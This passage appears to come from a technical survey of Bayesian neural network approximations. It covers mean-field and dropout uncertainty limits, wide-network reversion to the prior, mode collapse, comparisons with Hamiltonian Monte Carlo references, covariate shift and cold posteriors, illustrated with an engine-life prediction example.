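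The proofs no longer hold for a network whose layers are all uncertain. For a linear model, the mean-field approximation always has the right means, so only the widths can be wrong. A network's posterior has many peaks, and the approximation may also get the mean prediction wrong. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, show that changes to the weights that leave the likelihood unchanged create additional peaks or ridges, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot fit well. They link this to the underfitting others had seen in large networks and on small datasets. But depth might reduce the error, as Farquhar argues.

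Familiar inputs are also harder to identify for a network, because it learns its own features. In a linear model, familiarity depends on the directions in which the training inputs vary. The linear theorems also assume that the noise and prior variances are known and correct, but engineers often estimate them from the training data.

Odgers and colleagues tested full networks in only one small experiment. They used IVON to train two networks with two hidden layers on points from a sine wave, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider intervals where the data lay, as the linear theory would predict. Without the exact posterior of either network, one cannot tell how much of the extra width is an error. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) gives firmer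 support by proving that certain mean-field networks return to the prior as their layers become wider.

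## What is proved for neural networks: missing uncertainty between data clusters and wide networks that revert to the prior

Researchers have proved limits on what some approximations to the posterior can express when the weights in every layer are uncertain. The proofs also help to identify why an interval has the wrong width. The approximating family may have no member that gives the right predictions, or it may have a good member but a higher evidence lower bound for a bad one. The optimiser may also stop before it reaches the highest bound, and more careful training can fix only this last fault.

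### A limit on the variance between two test conditions

Suppose engineers have run engines at low and high load but never at medium load. On a scale where the average load is zero, the tests lie at −1 and 1. The epistemic variance should be small at both test loads and larger between them, where wear might follow a different course. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that two common approximations cannot produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. The output of such a network is

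f(x) = b + Σ wᵢ max(0, uᵢ·x + vᵢ).

Take two inputs p and q, and a point r on the straight line between them. Under any mean-field Gaussian,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

if one of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- p and q differ in only one input, which is negative at one and positive at the other, and r is closer to the zero of that input than p and q are.

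If the epistemic standard deviation is 2 flights at each test load, the variance at medium load is at most 8, so the standard deviation is at most 2.8 flights. If the high-load test were at 1.5 instead of 1, the bound would cover only the loads from −1 to 1.

The result for MC dropout is stricter. As long as dropout never removes inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input. On the straight line between any two inputs, the variance is therefore at most the larger of its values at those two inputs, so in the example the standard deviation at medium load is at most 2 flights.

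Both theorems hold for every setting of the weights' means and variances and for every dropout rate, so changing the prior, the optimiser or the amount of training cannot remove the limits they prove. The mean-field bound also applies to a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, if predictions are made by sampling weights from it.

### Why independent output weights cause the problem

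The proof applies the law of total variance to the hidden layer. Once the hidden-layer weights are fixed, each unit has a definite output hᵢ(x) = max(0, uᵢ·x + vᵢ), and the variance that remains is

Var(b) + Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)².

Each hᵢ² is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex, as is any sum of such terms with positive coefficients. This completes the proof for MC dropout, because MC dropout keeps the hidden-layer weights fixed.

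Under a mean-field Gaussian the hidden-layer weights vary too, which adds a term mᵢ² Var hᵢ(x) for each unit, where mᵢ is the mean of wᵢ. This term need not be convex. But on the lines that the theorem covers, Var hᵢ is no larger at r than at the positive end if the unit's average slope is positive, or at the negative end if it is negative. Summing over the units shows that the variance at r is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends, whereas for MC dropout it is at most the larger of the two.

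Correlated output weights would add to the output variance terms of the form 2 Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) hᵢhⱼ, which can be negative. A network with three hidden units is enough to show the effect. The hidden units output max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and their output weights are s, −2s and s, where s is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 20 flights. The network's output is a triangular bump that equals s at medium load and is zero at both test loads. The table compares it with a network whose output weights have the same variances but are independent.

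| Output weights | Standard deviation at load −1 (flights) | At load 0 | At load 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 20 | 57 |

Training must reduce the 57 at high load, because there are data there. It can do so only by shrinking the variances of the output weights, which also removes the uncertainty at medium load.

### What the exact posterior does between the clusters

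Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone is not an error. The theorems therefore matter only if the exact posterior of a neural network is more uncertain between clusters than at them.

Foong and colleagues tested this with two clusters of points, centred near (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Their references for the exact posterior were 250,000 draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the posterior of a Gaussian process, which has an exact formula. A network becomes this process as its width grows without limit, if the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer. The two references agreed almost perfectly, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference and MC dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.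 Since all the methods used the same model or its wide limit, the approximations caused this overconfidence.

Standard test sets hide this failure because they are random samples of the whole dataset. In the earlier *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and colleagues therefore sorted each of several public datasets by one input, trained on the outer thirds and tested on the middle third. They repeated this for every input. On the energy and naval propulsion datasets, the mean-field network failed about as badly as a single trained network with no epistemic variance. The single network's average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units below that of the linearised Laplace approximation, and even a ten-unit gap means the network gave the outcomes about 22,000 times less probability density. The linearised Laplace approximation, which keeps the correlations between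 weights, was the only method that did well on the random splits without failing badly on the middle-third splits.

Foong and colleagues also used the same naval dataset to test how well uncertainty estimates guide the choice of the next experiment. The dataset has 11,934 records with 14 inputs each, and most of the variation lies along a single direction, so many records fall between others. They started with five random records, then added the record with the highest predictive variance 50 times, retraining after each addition. The table gives the final root mean square error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

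| Method | One hidden layer, chosen by variance | One hidden layer, chosen at random | Four hidden layers, chosen by variance | Four hidden layers, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process limit | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing data points by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to a third but made the shallow approximate networks far worse than choosing at random. The mean-field network never sampled many of the clusters, including all those closest to the average record, where it was most confident. MC dropout repeatedly sampled the same places because its variance there did not fall. Farquhar argues that scores from such experiments also reflect factors unrelated to posterior quality, such as the bias from training on selected data. But that bias also affects the Gaussian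 process, which still benefited from choosing by variance.

### How far the bound reaches with many inputs

Farquhar also objects that the mean-field theorem is weak when there are many inputs. It covers only certain lines, and moving or rotating the data changes which ones. It extends to every point inside a box centred on the origin, but the limit on the variance there is the sum of the variances at all the corners. With 10 inputs the box has 1,024 corners, so a standard deviation of 2 flights at each corner would still allow a standard deviation of 64 flights inside. With the 540 inputs of the turbofan network, the limit is useless.

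This objection does not apply to the theorem for MC dropout, which holds along every line for any number of inputs. At a point surrounded by training data, the variance cannot exceed the largest variance among the surrounding points. With many inputs, though, few new cases lie inside the region that the training data surround. For the mean-field approximation, Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in five dimensions. The mean-field theorem does not cover the lines between these clusters, but the uncertainty was missing there too, so the failure seems to extend beyond what the theorem proves.

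If dropout also removes inputs, the variance no longer has to be convex, but another limit applies at any depth. In a network whose only input is load, dropout removes that input with probability p, and the network then makes the same prediction for low and high load. If the standard deviation is below ε at both loads, the two mean predictions can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). With a dropout rate of 0.05, a network that predicts 80 flights at low load and 20 at high load must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 4.7 flights at one of them, however much data it is trained on.

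### What a second hidden layer makes possible

The bounds for one hidden layer do not apply to networks with two. Foong and colleagues proved that for any continuous mean function g(x) and any continuous, non-negative variance function h(x) on a bounded region, some network with two hidden layers matches both arbitrarily closely. This holds for mean-field Gaussians and for MC dropout that does not drop inputs.

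The mean-field construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. Because the earlier weights have almost no variance, these units can compute nearly fixed functions of the input. One outputs g(x), up to a constant, and has an output weight fixed near 1. The other outputs √h(x) and has a random output weight z with mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction is therefore close to

g(x) + z√h(x),

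which has the required mean and variance. To be uncertain only at medium load, the second unit needs to output 2 flights at the test loads and 20 between them. The theorem does not cover the relationship between predictions at different inputs. In this construction the same z applies to all of them, so if the network is too optimistic about one engine, it is too optimistic about every engine.

In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) prove the stronger result behind Farquhar's defence of the mean-field approximation. With enough width, a network with two hidden layers can reproduce the whole predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance. The proof uses one random weight as a source of noise, which the rest of the network turns into the required distribution.

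Their argument that depth can replace correlations is simplest without nonlinearities, where three weight matrices A, B and C act as the single matrix ABC. If A and C are fixed and the entries of B are independent Gaussians, the entries of ABC are correlated, and their covariance has the Kronecker-factored form that some Laplace approximations use. Three mean-field layers are therefore at least as expressive as one layer with that covariance. They cannot match every covariance matrix, because with 100 units per layer they have 60,000 adjustable numbers, while a single layer with a full covariance matrix has 50 million.

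To test whether real posteriors behave this way, Farquhar and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights of networks that separate two crescents of points. Each network had about 1,000 weights. They then fitted two Gaussians to the main peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the approximation much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones.

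Farquhar and colleagues' evidence from large image classifiers is less reassuring for anyone who needs an interval. They compare two versions of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. One version includes correlations between weights and the other does not. On ImageNet, one network classified 78.6% of images correctly with either version, but its calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.020 when correlations were included. For another network, the error fell from 0.057 to 0.028. They regard the differences between the versions as small. That is true of accuracy, but including correlations roughly halved the calibration error for both networks.

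### Whether training finds the good solutions

To test whether maximising the evidence lower bound leads to such a solution, Foong and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the Gaussian process limit by that of the approximation at 300 points on the line through their two clusters. A ratio of 10 means the approximation gives a standard deviation of 2 flights where the Gaussian process gives 20. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, both mean-field inference and MC dropout often had ratios of about 10 between the clusters and were somewhat too uncertain at the clusters. Adding depth did not help, although the theorem guarantees good solutions exist with two or more hidden layers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed close to the Gaussian process with one and two hidden layers, the only depths they tried for it.

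Foong and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the effects of the approximating family, the objective and the optimiser. They first ignored the lower bound and trained networks directly to match a target variance that was high between the clusters. This failed with one hidden layer, as the theorems require, but succeeded with two. They then started ordinary variational training from such a solution, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They shifted gradually to the variational objective, in steps of a tenth, then trained on it alone for another 100,000 iterations. The uncertainty between the clusters disappeared. The optimiser had started at a good solution and moved away from it, which suggests that the objective caused the loss of uncertainty.

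The form of the bound suggests why. Its data term contains no training points from the gap, so uncertainty there does not raise the bound. Its penalty term lowers the bound for the two-unit construction, which needs weights with almost no variance. Cutting one weight's standard deviation to a thousandth of the prior's lowers the bound by 6.4. Doing this for the 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 units lowers it by 16,000. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own construction may have a very low bound for the same reason.

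Farquhar later gave an example in which a trained network did show some of the missing uncertainty. A mean-field network with one hidden layer, trained on two separate stretches of a sine wave, showed little uncertainty between them. One with three layers showed much more, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But Farquhar had tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to find the right balance between prior and data, and an engineer with no tests at medium load has no data there for tuning the temperature.

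The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other, and much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things. Farquhar and colleagues look mainly at classification scores and the shape of the posterior over weights, often in large networks. Foong and colleagues compare predictive variances in small regression problems. A model of component life trained on a few test conditions is much more like these small regression problems, so a second hidden layer does not guarantee that its predictive interval will widen between those conditions.

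### Wide networks that ignore the data

In wide networks, the mean-field approximation instead gives intervals that are too wide where there are data. Coker and colleagues proved that, for any fixed dataset and any depth, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation approach those of the prior as the layers become wider. The proof assumes Gaussian noise with a constant variance, the usual independent Gaussian prior, and an activation function that is odd (reversing the sign of the input only reverses the sign of the output) and has a bounded slope. It covers the hyperbolic tangent, linear units and, because a constant offset makes no difference, the sigmoid. An output bias can still learn the average outcome, so a very wide network of this kind would predict the fleet's average life for every engine. The exact posterior would instead approach that of the Gaussian process, which does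 fit the data.

A linear network with one input x, M hidden units and no biases is simple enough to work through. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ uᵢwᵢx,

and every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Suppose ten engines with x = 1 last on average 10 flights longer than the rest of the fleet, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 flights, and one unit of output stands for 10 flights. If the network is wide, the exact posterior predicts 9.1 extra flights, with an epistemic standard deviation of 3.0.

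Under the mean-field approximation, the mean output at x = 1 is the sum of the products of the weights' means, divided by √M. The penalty for moving those means away from zero is half the sum of their squares. Half the sum of two squares is never less than the product of the two numbers, so a mean output of μ adds at least √M μ to the penalty. It improves the fit to ten engines by less than 10μ. With M = 100 or more hidden units, the penalty therefore outweighs the better fit for every positive μ, and the best mean-field approximation predicts no extra flights. With 1,000 units, its standard deviation is 9.9 flights, almost the same as the prior's 10.

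The general proof follows the same lines. The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, so the best approximation can depart from it only as far as the better fit pays for, and this limit does not grow with the width. With an odd activation, a hidden unit's average output is zero unless its incoming weights have nonzero means. Both the incoming and the outgoing weights must therefore move. For one hidden layer and D inputs, the mean prediction differs from the prior's by at most

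(2/3) KL √((1 + ‖x‖²/D) / M),

where KL is the divergence of the approximation from the prior. If this is 100 and the inputs have a typical size of 1, the limit is 9.4 with 100 units and 0.94 with 10,000. For outcomes scaled to about 1, it therefore says nothing about networks of ordinary width, and Coker and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose for practical use.

Their experiments show reversion at much smaller widths. With two training points, at −1 and 1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the network had more than 1,000 units. With more data, reversion takes a wider network. In the example with ten engines, the critical width is the square of the number of engines, and the general bounds for one hidden layer also grow with the square of the amount of data. For deeper networks, the width that guarantees reversion grows even faster with the amount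 of data, but whether these networks actually revert more slowly as width increases is an open question.

The theorem fails for rectified linear units. Their average output under the prior is positive and depends on the input, so only the outgoing weights need to move. If each outgoing weight has a mean of 1/√M, the total penalty is ½ at any width M, and the mean prediction varies with the input. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset that a network of about four million units could fit, but on the dataset with two points, the same kind of network stayed close to the prior. On all the datasets they tried, wider networks fitted worse with either activation.

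A network that ignores the data can give wide or narrow intervals, depending on how its output scales with the number of hidden units, M. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) studies networks that divide the sum over hidden units by M instead of √M. If the divergence from the prior stays bounded, the mean prediction shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, and the mean square of the prediction at least as fast as 1/M. In the example, this scaling would reduce the prior standard deviation from 10 flights to 0.3 with 1,000 hidden units. The network would again learn nothing, but its predictions would show almost no epistemic uncertainty.

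*Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (Descours, Huix and colleagues, 2024) adopts a remedy from that work, dividing the penalty term by the number of hidden units so that the data term keeps its influence in the limit of infinite width. But for a network with 1,000 hidden units, this has the same effect as counting every engine 1,000 times. This is an extreme form of the tempering that many practitioners already use, and it makes the epistemic variance depend on the network's size.

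### Pruned units and interchangeable units

Variational training often disables part of a network, even at moderate widths, as Trippe and Turner described in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018). Coker and colleagues explain this through the penalty term. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights concentrate at zero, the unit no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the penalty.

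Pruning a unit connected to all 540 inputs of the turbofan network can raise the bound considerably. Keeping each incoming weight ten times narrower than the prior lowers the bound by 1.8 per weight, or about 980 in total. Pruning the unit by narrowing a single outgoing weight to a thousandth of the prior's width lowers it by only 6.4. Training will therefore prune a unit like this unless it improves the log-likelihood by more than about 970. Training prunes more units as the network grows, and simpler models that leave no room for pruning often perform better. Pruning also affects the interval, because a unit that cannot influence the output adds nothing to the epistemic variance.

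The symmetry between hidden units adds to the pressure towards the prior. Because reordering the units doesn't change the predictions, the posterior has an equal copy of each peak for every ordering. A mean-field approximation that sits on one of K separate copies makes the same predictions as a mixture spread evenly over all K, but its divergence from the prior, which the training objective penalizes, is larger by log K. This difference is 31 for a layer of 16 units and 5,900 for one of 1,000.

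This penalty affects training because it varies between approximations. It is zero when all the units have the same distribution, as they do under the prior, and it grows as they take on different roles. The lower bound therefore favours networks whose units have not specialised, and these fit the data poorly. Better optimisation cannot remove the penalty, because it is part of the mean-field objective. To isolate its effect, Kurle and colleagues compared a mean-field approximation with one that averages over all the transformations that leave the likelihood unchanged. They built both from the same approximation to the likelihood, so the two differed only in how they treated these symmetries.

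### Why a mean-field approximation keeps only one peak

Some peaks of the posterior make different predictions, so it matters which ones the approximation covers. A single Gaussian fits only one of them because it has only one peak itself. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved that an approximation with independent weights also fits only one, even when each weight's distribution can have any shape, including one with several peaks.

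Suppose the posterior of two weights has peaks at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent, could give each weight two peaks, at −5 and 5. But half its draws would then land near (−5, 5) or (5, −5), where the posterior is practically zero, and this makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence large. If the approximation keeps only one peak, the divergence is only 0.69. For this example, the theorem implies that the best approximation puts at most 0.3% of its probability in one of the two quadrants that contain a peak. Any algorithm that finds the best mean-field approximation will show this collapse.

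The choice of peak can also be unstable. If the peaks are completely separate and the weights are independent within each, the approximation keeps whichever peak has more than half the probability. If data from a few new engines then shifted the balance from 51:49 to 49:51, the whole approximation would move from one explanation to the other. If the balance is exactly even, the result depends on where the optimiser starts.

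When the weights are correlated within a peak, the approximation may not even keep the more probable peak, because it is also penalized for correlations it cannot represent. Suppose one peak has independent weights and the other has three pairs of weights, each with a correlation of 0.95. According to the formula of Sheng and colleagues, the approximation keeps the peak with independent weights whenever that peak holds more than 3% of the probability, so it can discard a peak that holds 97%.

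Sheng and colleagues propose learning a rotation of the axes together with the independent distributions. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees puts both peaks on the same axis, so a single two-peaked distribution along that axis covers both. In their numerical studies, the method covers the peaks in statistical mixture models better. They leave a general remedy for more than two peaks to future work. For a large network, a full rotation would need about as many numbers as the full covariance matrix that the mean-field approximation is meant to avoid.

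## Experiments that compare approximations with a reference posterior

The theorems prove that some approximations must fail, but they rarely give the size of the error in a particular network. To measure it, researchers run a sampler, usually Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, that is far too slow for everyday use. They treat its draws as the posterior and compare the resulting predictions with those of faster methods. Every method must use the same network, prior, likelihood and training data, so that only the approximation differs.

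Researchers compare predictions instead of weights, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. For classifiers, they measure agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which the approximation and the reference rank the same class highest. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. If the reference gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for an input and the approximation gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the two agree on the top class, but the total variation for that input is 0.20.

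For a single input, total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. If the total variation for an engine is 0.1, the chance of failure within 20 flights could be 12% under the reference and 2% under the approximation. Both measures can be computed without observed outcomes, which is useful when failures are rare. But a small distance shows only that the approximation is close to the posterior, which may itself predict badly.

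### A reference from 512 processors

The first large experiment of this kind was *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, in which Pavel Izmailov, Sharad Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 Google TPU chips in 2021. One of their networks was ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, somewhat more than the turbofan network has. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Another network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. On the photographs, each draw took about 70,000 leapfrog steps, each of which needed a gradient over the full training set. The sampling took more than 60 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred.

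The table gives the distances from the reference on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, rounded.

| Method | Agreement with the reference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Another chain of the same sampler | 94% | 0.07 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 92% | 0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 92% | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89% | 0.14 |
| Single trained network | 85% | 0.19 |

The first row shows how much of each distance could come from the sampler's randomness. Deep ensembles, which are not designed to approximate the posterior, came about as close to it as the Langevin sampler and closer than mean-field inference. Single networks, ensembles and mean-field inference all gave more confident predictions than the reference. The Langevin sampler gave slightly less confident ones, as expected, because small batches add noise to its draws.

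Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample small networks on regression datasets from the UCI repository, where it generally predicted as well as the alternatives or better. On the photographs, its accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than that of ordinary training. These results suggested that a closer approximation to the posterior would also give better predictions, but in some earlier experiments it did not.

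### Better scores than the posterior

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared ten methods with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on problems with one or two inputs. In one problem, the true function was a cubic curve. The 80 training points lay between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, and the test points also covered the gap between these ranges.

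Probabilistic backpropagation, which passes means and variances through the layers instead of drawing weights, gave the same mean curve as the reference but a far narrower interval in the gap. Its negative log-likelihood was better than the reference's (0.25 compared with 0.42), even though its interval was too narrow, because the true curve happened to pass close to the mean. The network and its prior allowed many different curves through the gap, so the wider interval of the reference posterior was correct.

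The same thing can happen with engines tested at low and high load but not between them. Suppose the posterior predicts that engines at medium load will last 50 flights, with a standard deviation of 20, and an approximation predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the engines last 50 flights on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the approximation has an expected negative log-likelihood of 3.7 and the posterior 4.0. If they last 80 flights on average, with the same standard deviation, the approximation scores 8.2 and the posterior 5.2. A test set in which medium-load engines last about as long as predicted will therefore favour the approximation, even though it understates the posterior's uncertainty.

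In a second problem, Yao and colleagues chose a function that suited the network better and left only two training points in the middle of the range. The scores then tracked the quality of the approximation more closely.

| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86% | 1.79 | 1.4 |
| Stochastic-gradient version of it | 86% | 2.62 | 1.3 |
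| Deep ensemble | 84% | 1.50 | 6.7 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 75% | 1.37 | 3.6 |
| MC dropout | 60% | 1.64 | 6.0 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 46% | 1.67 | 41 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 32% | 0.81 | 107 |

The intervals from Bayes by Backprop were nearly as wide as the reference intervals on average, but contained about half as many outcomes. Much of this shortfall came from inaccurate predicted means, since Bayes by Backprop had a root mean square error of 2.33, compared with 0.85 for the reference. Even the reference intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, although Yao and colleagues had designed the problem to suit the model.

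They conclude that methods built to capture correlations between weights do not necessarily approximate the posterior better. In this problem, such methods reached 63% to 65% coverage, well above Bayes by Backprop but far below the reference. Ensembles gave good intervals when training happened to find different solutions and poor ones when the solutions were similar.

### Sampling for the price of training

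Sommer and Rügamer argue that accurate sampling no longer requires 512 processors, so it can be useful for more than judging approximations. They say that sampling from an already trained network now takes about as long as the training did, whereas older methods and software took 10 to 100 times as long.

One example uses the airfoil dataset from the UCI repository, in which a network with three hidden layers of 16 units predicts the noise of a wing section in a wind tunnel. The experiment, run on ten processor cores, compared mean-field inference, a Laplace approximation and deep ensembles with sampling chains that started from trained networks and supplied 1,000 draws each. A single chain had a better predictive density than an ensemble of ten networks, and ten chains did better still. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match the single chain, and training them took longer than running the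 chain, even in parallel.

The advantage shifts to the ensemble once the model is in use, because each prediction takes 35 passes through the network with the ensemble and 1,000 with the chain. Sommer and Rügamer put the computation for a prediction from some recent Bayesian networks at up to 1,000 times that of an ordinary network, even after spreading the work over ten cores.

They also collect results for larger networks from other papers. Lower negative log-likelihood is better. The last row gives the probability that an unfamiliar text receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so higher is better.

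| Network | Sampled weights | Task and measure | Baseline | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood | 0.30 (deep ensemble) | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette photographs, negative log-likelihood | 0.99 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
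| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |

These results are good evidence that sampling is practical at this scale, but weaker evidence that the samplers found the posterior. Every measure in the table assesses predictions, and Yao and colleagues' cubic curve shows that a poor approximation can score well. Two of the four baselines are also single trained models, which are easier to beat than an ensemble. The language model's loss on ordinary English text rose slightly with sampling, from 4.20 to 4.40.

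### Exact inference on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers want a Bayesian network mainly for its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, but the sampled posterior did surprisingly badly on such inputs. In the 512-processor experiment, the sampled ResNet-20 classified 44% of heavily pixelated test photographs correctly, while a single trained network classified 69% correctly. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) followed up this result.

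They trace the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. If an input is zero in every training example, the weights attached to it don't affect any prediction on the training data, so the likelihood contains no information about them. With an independent prior, their posterior is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights sets them to zero. When the input later takes another value, it has no effect on the trained network's prediction, but each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by random weights.

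Suppose a network predicts engine life from a layer of 100 rectified linear units, and each unit of output adds half a flight. For one engine, every hidden unit outputs 1, so the network predicts 50 flights. One input is a valve sensor that read zero on every training flight, and the weights attached to it have a prior standard deviation of 1. On a later flight the sensor reads 2, although the valve has no effect on engine life. This adds a random term with a standard deviation of 2 to the input of every hidden unit. Because the units cut off negative values, their average output rises to 1.40 and the predicted life to 70 flights. The random parts largely cancel across the 100 units, so the epistemic standard deviation is only 7.4 flights. The 95% interval for the average life runs from 55 to 84 flights and misses the correct value of 50.

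In a linear model, the random terms would widen the interval but leave the mean at 50, which is what an operator would want when a reading is unfamiliar. The nonlinearity causes the shift in the mean.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. In their experiments, sums that were only nearly constant had almost the same effect. This is a serious concern for engineering data because, for example, if two redundant temperature sensors always agree in training, the difference between their readings is constant until one of them drifts. The turbofan network takes each of its 18 measurements at 30 successive moments, so many differences between inputs barely vary. In very small datasets, more sums are constant by chance. In experiments with little training data, the sampled posterior could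 also predict worse than a single trained network.

Their other tests used small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. With one common prior, sampled networks did no better than guessing on digits with altered brightness or added fog, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Noise did the most damage, as the theory predicts, because it breaks the constant sums. Rotating or shifting the digits tends to preserve those sums and did much less harm. Ensembles largely avoid the problem because each member's unused weights are near zero. Other approximations, such as MC dropout, avoid it because they depart from the posterior and stay close to an ordinary trained network.

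As a remedy, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues give the first layer a prior whose covariance follows that of the inputs,

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance of the weights is then only ε. This made the sampled networks competitive with ensembles in most tests, though a single network still did better on images with altered contrast.

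All these tests measured accuracy. An operator might judge the remedy differently, because a network that ignores the valve sensor does not widen its interval when the sensor gives an unusual reading. It still predicts 50 flights, which is right if the valve does not matter but wrong if the reading is a sign of damage.

### Cold posteriors and the search for a cause

Sampling from the posterior had also given poor predictions on ordinary test data. Wenzel and colleagues, who named the cold posterior effect in 2020, found that ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 predicted worse when sampled at a temperature of one than after ordinary training. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and the predicted probabilities, and even at 0.0001 the sampled networks beat a single trained one. For a network that classified film reviews, temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best. They also listed earlier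 papers whose good results depended on a temperature below one or a reduced prior penalty, in one case because of a programming mistake.

A posterior can predict badly only if the prior is wrong, the likelihood is wrong, or the computation did not find the posterior. To test the computation, Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from the prior and used them to generate artificial data, which makes both the prior and the likelihood correct. On these data, their small-batch sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both predicted best at a temperature of one. The sampler therefore worked on small networks, which left the prior and the likelihood as the most likely causes of poor predictions in larger ones.

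Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues then pointed to data augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training photographs, as an explanation for the benefit of cooling. Cooling the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues to a temperature of 0.1 raised accuracy from about 87% to 91% with augmentation, but lowered it from about 87% to 85% without. Augmentation makes the likelihood inaccurate because several copies of one photograph are neither a single observation nor several independent ones.

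Data curation can also make the likelihood wrong. Curators often keep only photographs that several people labelled the same way, so each label carries more evidence than the model assumes. A similar error could arise in a fatigue dataset where each record is the average of four tests but the likelihood uses the noise variance of a single test. Raising that likelihood to the fourth power, which amounts to a temperature of ¼, would correct it. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the cold posterior effect in image classifiers. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own, so no single explanation is likely to cover every case. In all these cases, according to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024),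 cooling helps only if the posterior at a temperature of one underfits, which means that it fits even the training data worse than the model could.

The approximation can also produce the cold posterior effect by itself. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues trained image classifiers without data augmentation, using seven approximate methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The results depended heavily on the method, but hardly changed when a heavier-tailed prior replaced a Gaussian one. Mean-field methods improved markedly at lower temperatures, whereas methods that push a set of networks apart in weight space were barely affected by temperature and predicted better overall. The mean-field result agrees with the proof for linear models that mean-field intervals are too wide on familiar inputs.

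Cheng and colleagues advise engineers to choose the method first, then tune the temperature, and only then consider the prior. The evidence supports this order for classifiers with simple priors. But they kept the scale of each prior fixed, and an earlier study with a stochastic-gradient sampler had found that heavier tails help. They also chose training settings by validation accuracy, which is a weak guide to the quality of uncertainty estimates. The mean-field optimiser IVON was among the weakest methods, although it had done well in its inventors' experiments. The search varied its learning rate and batch size but not its initial curvature value, and IVON is very sensitive to that value. The study also had no reference posterior, so it cannot show which method best approximated the posterior.

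### Weights that look like the prior

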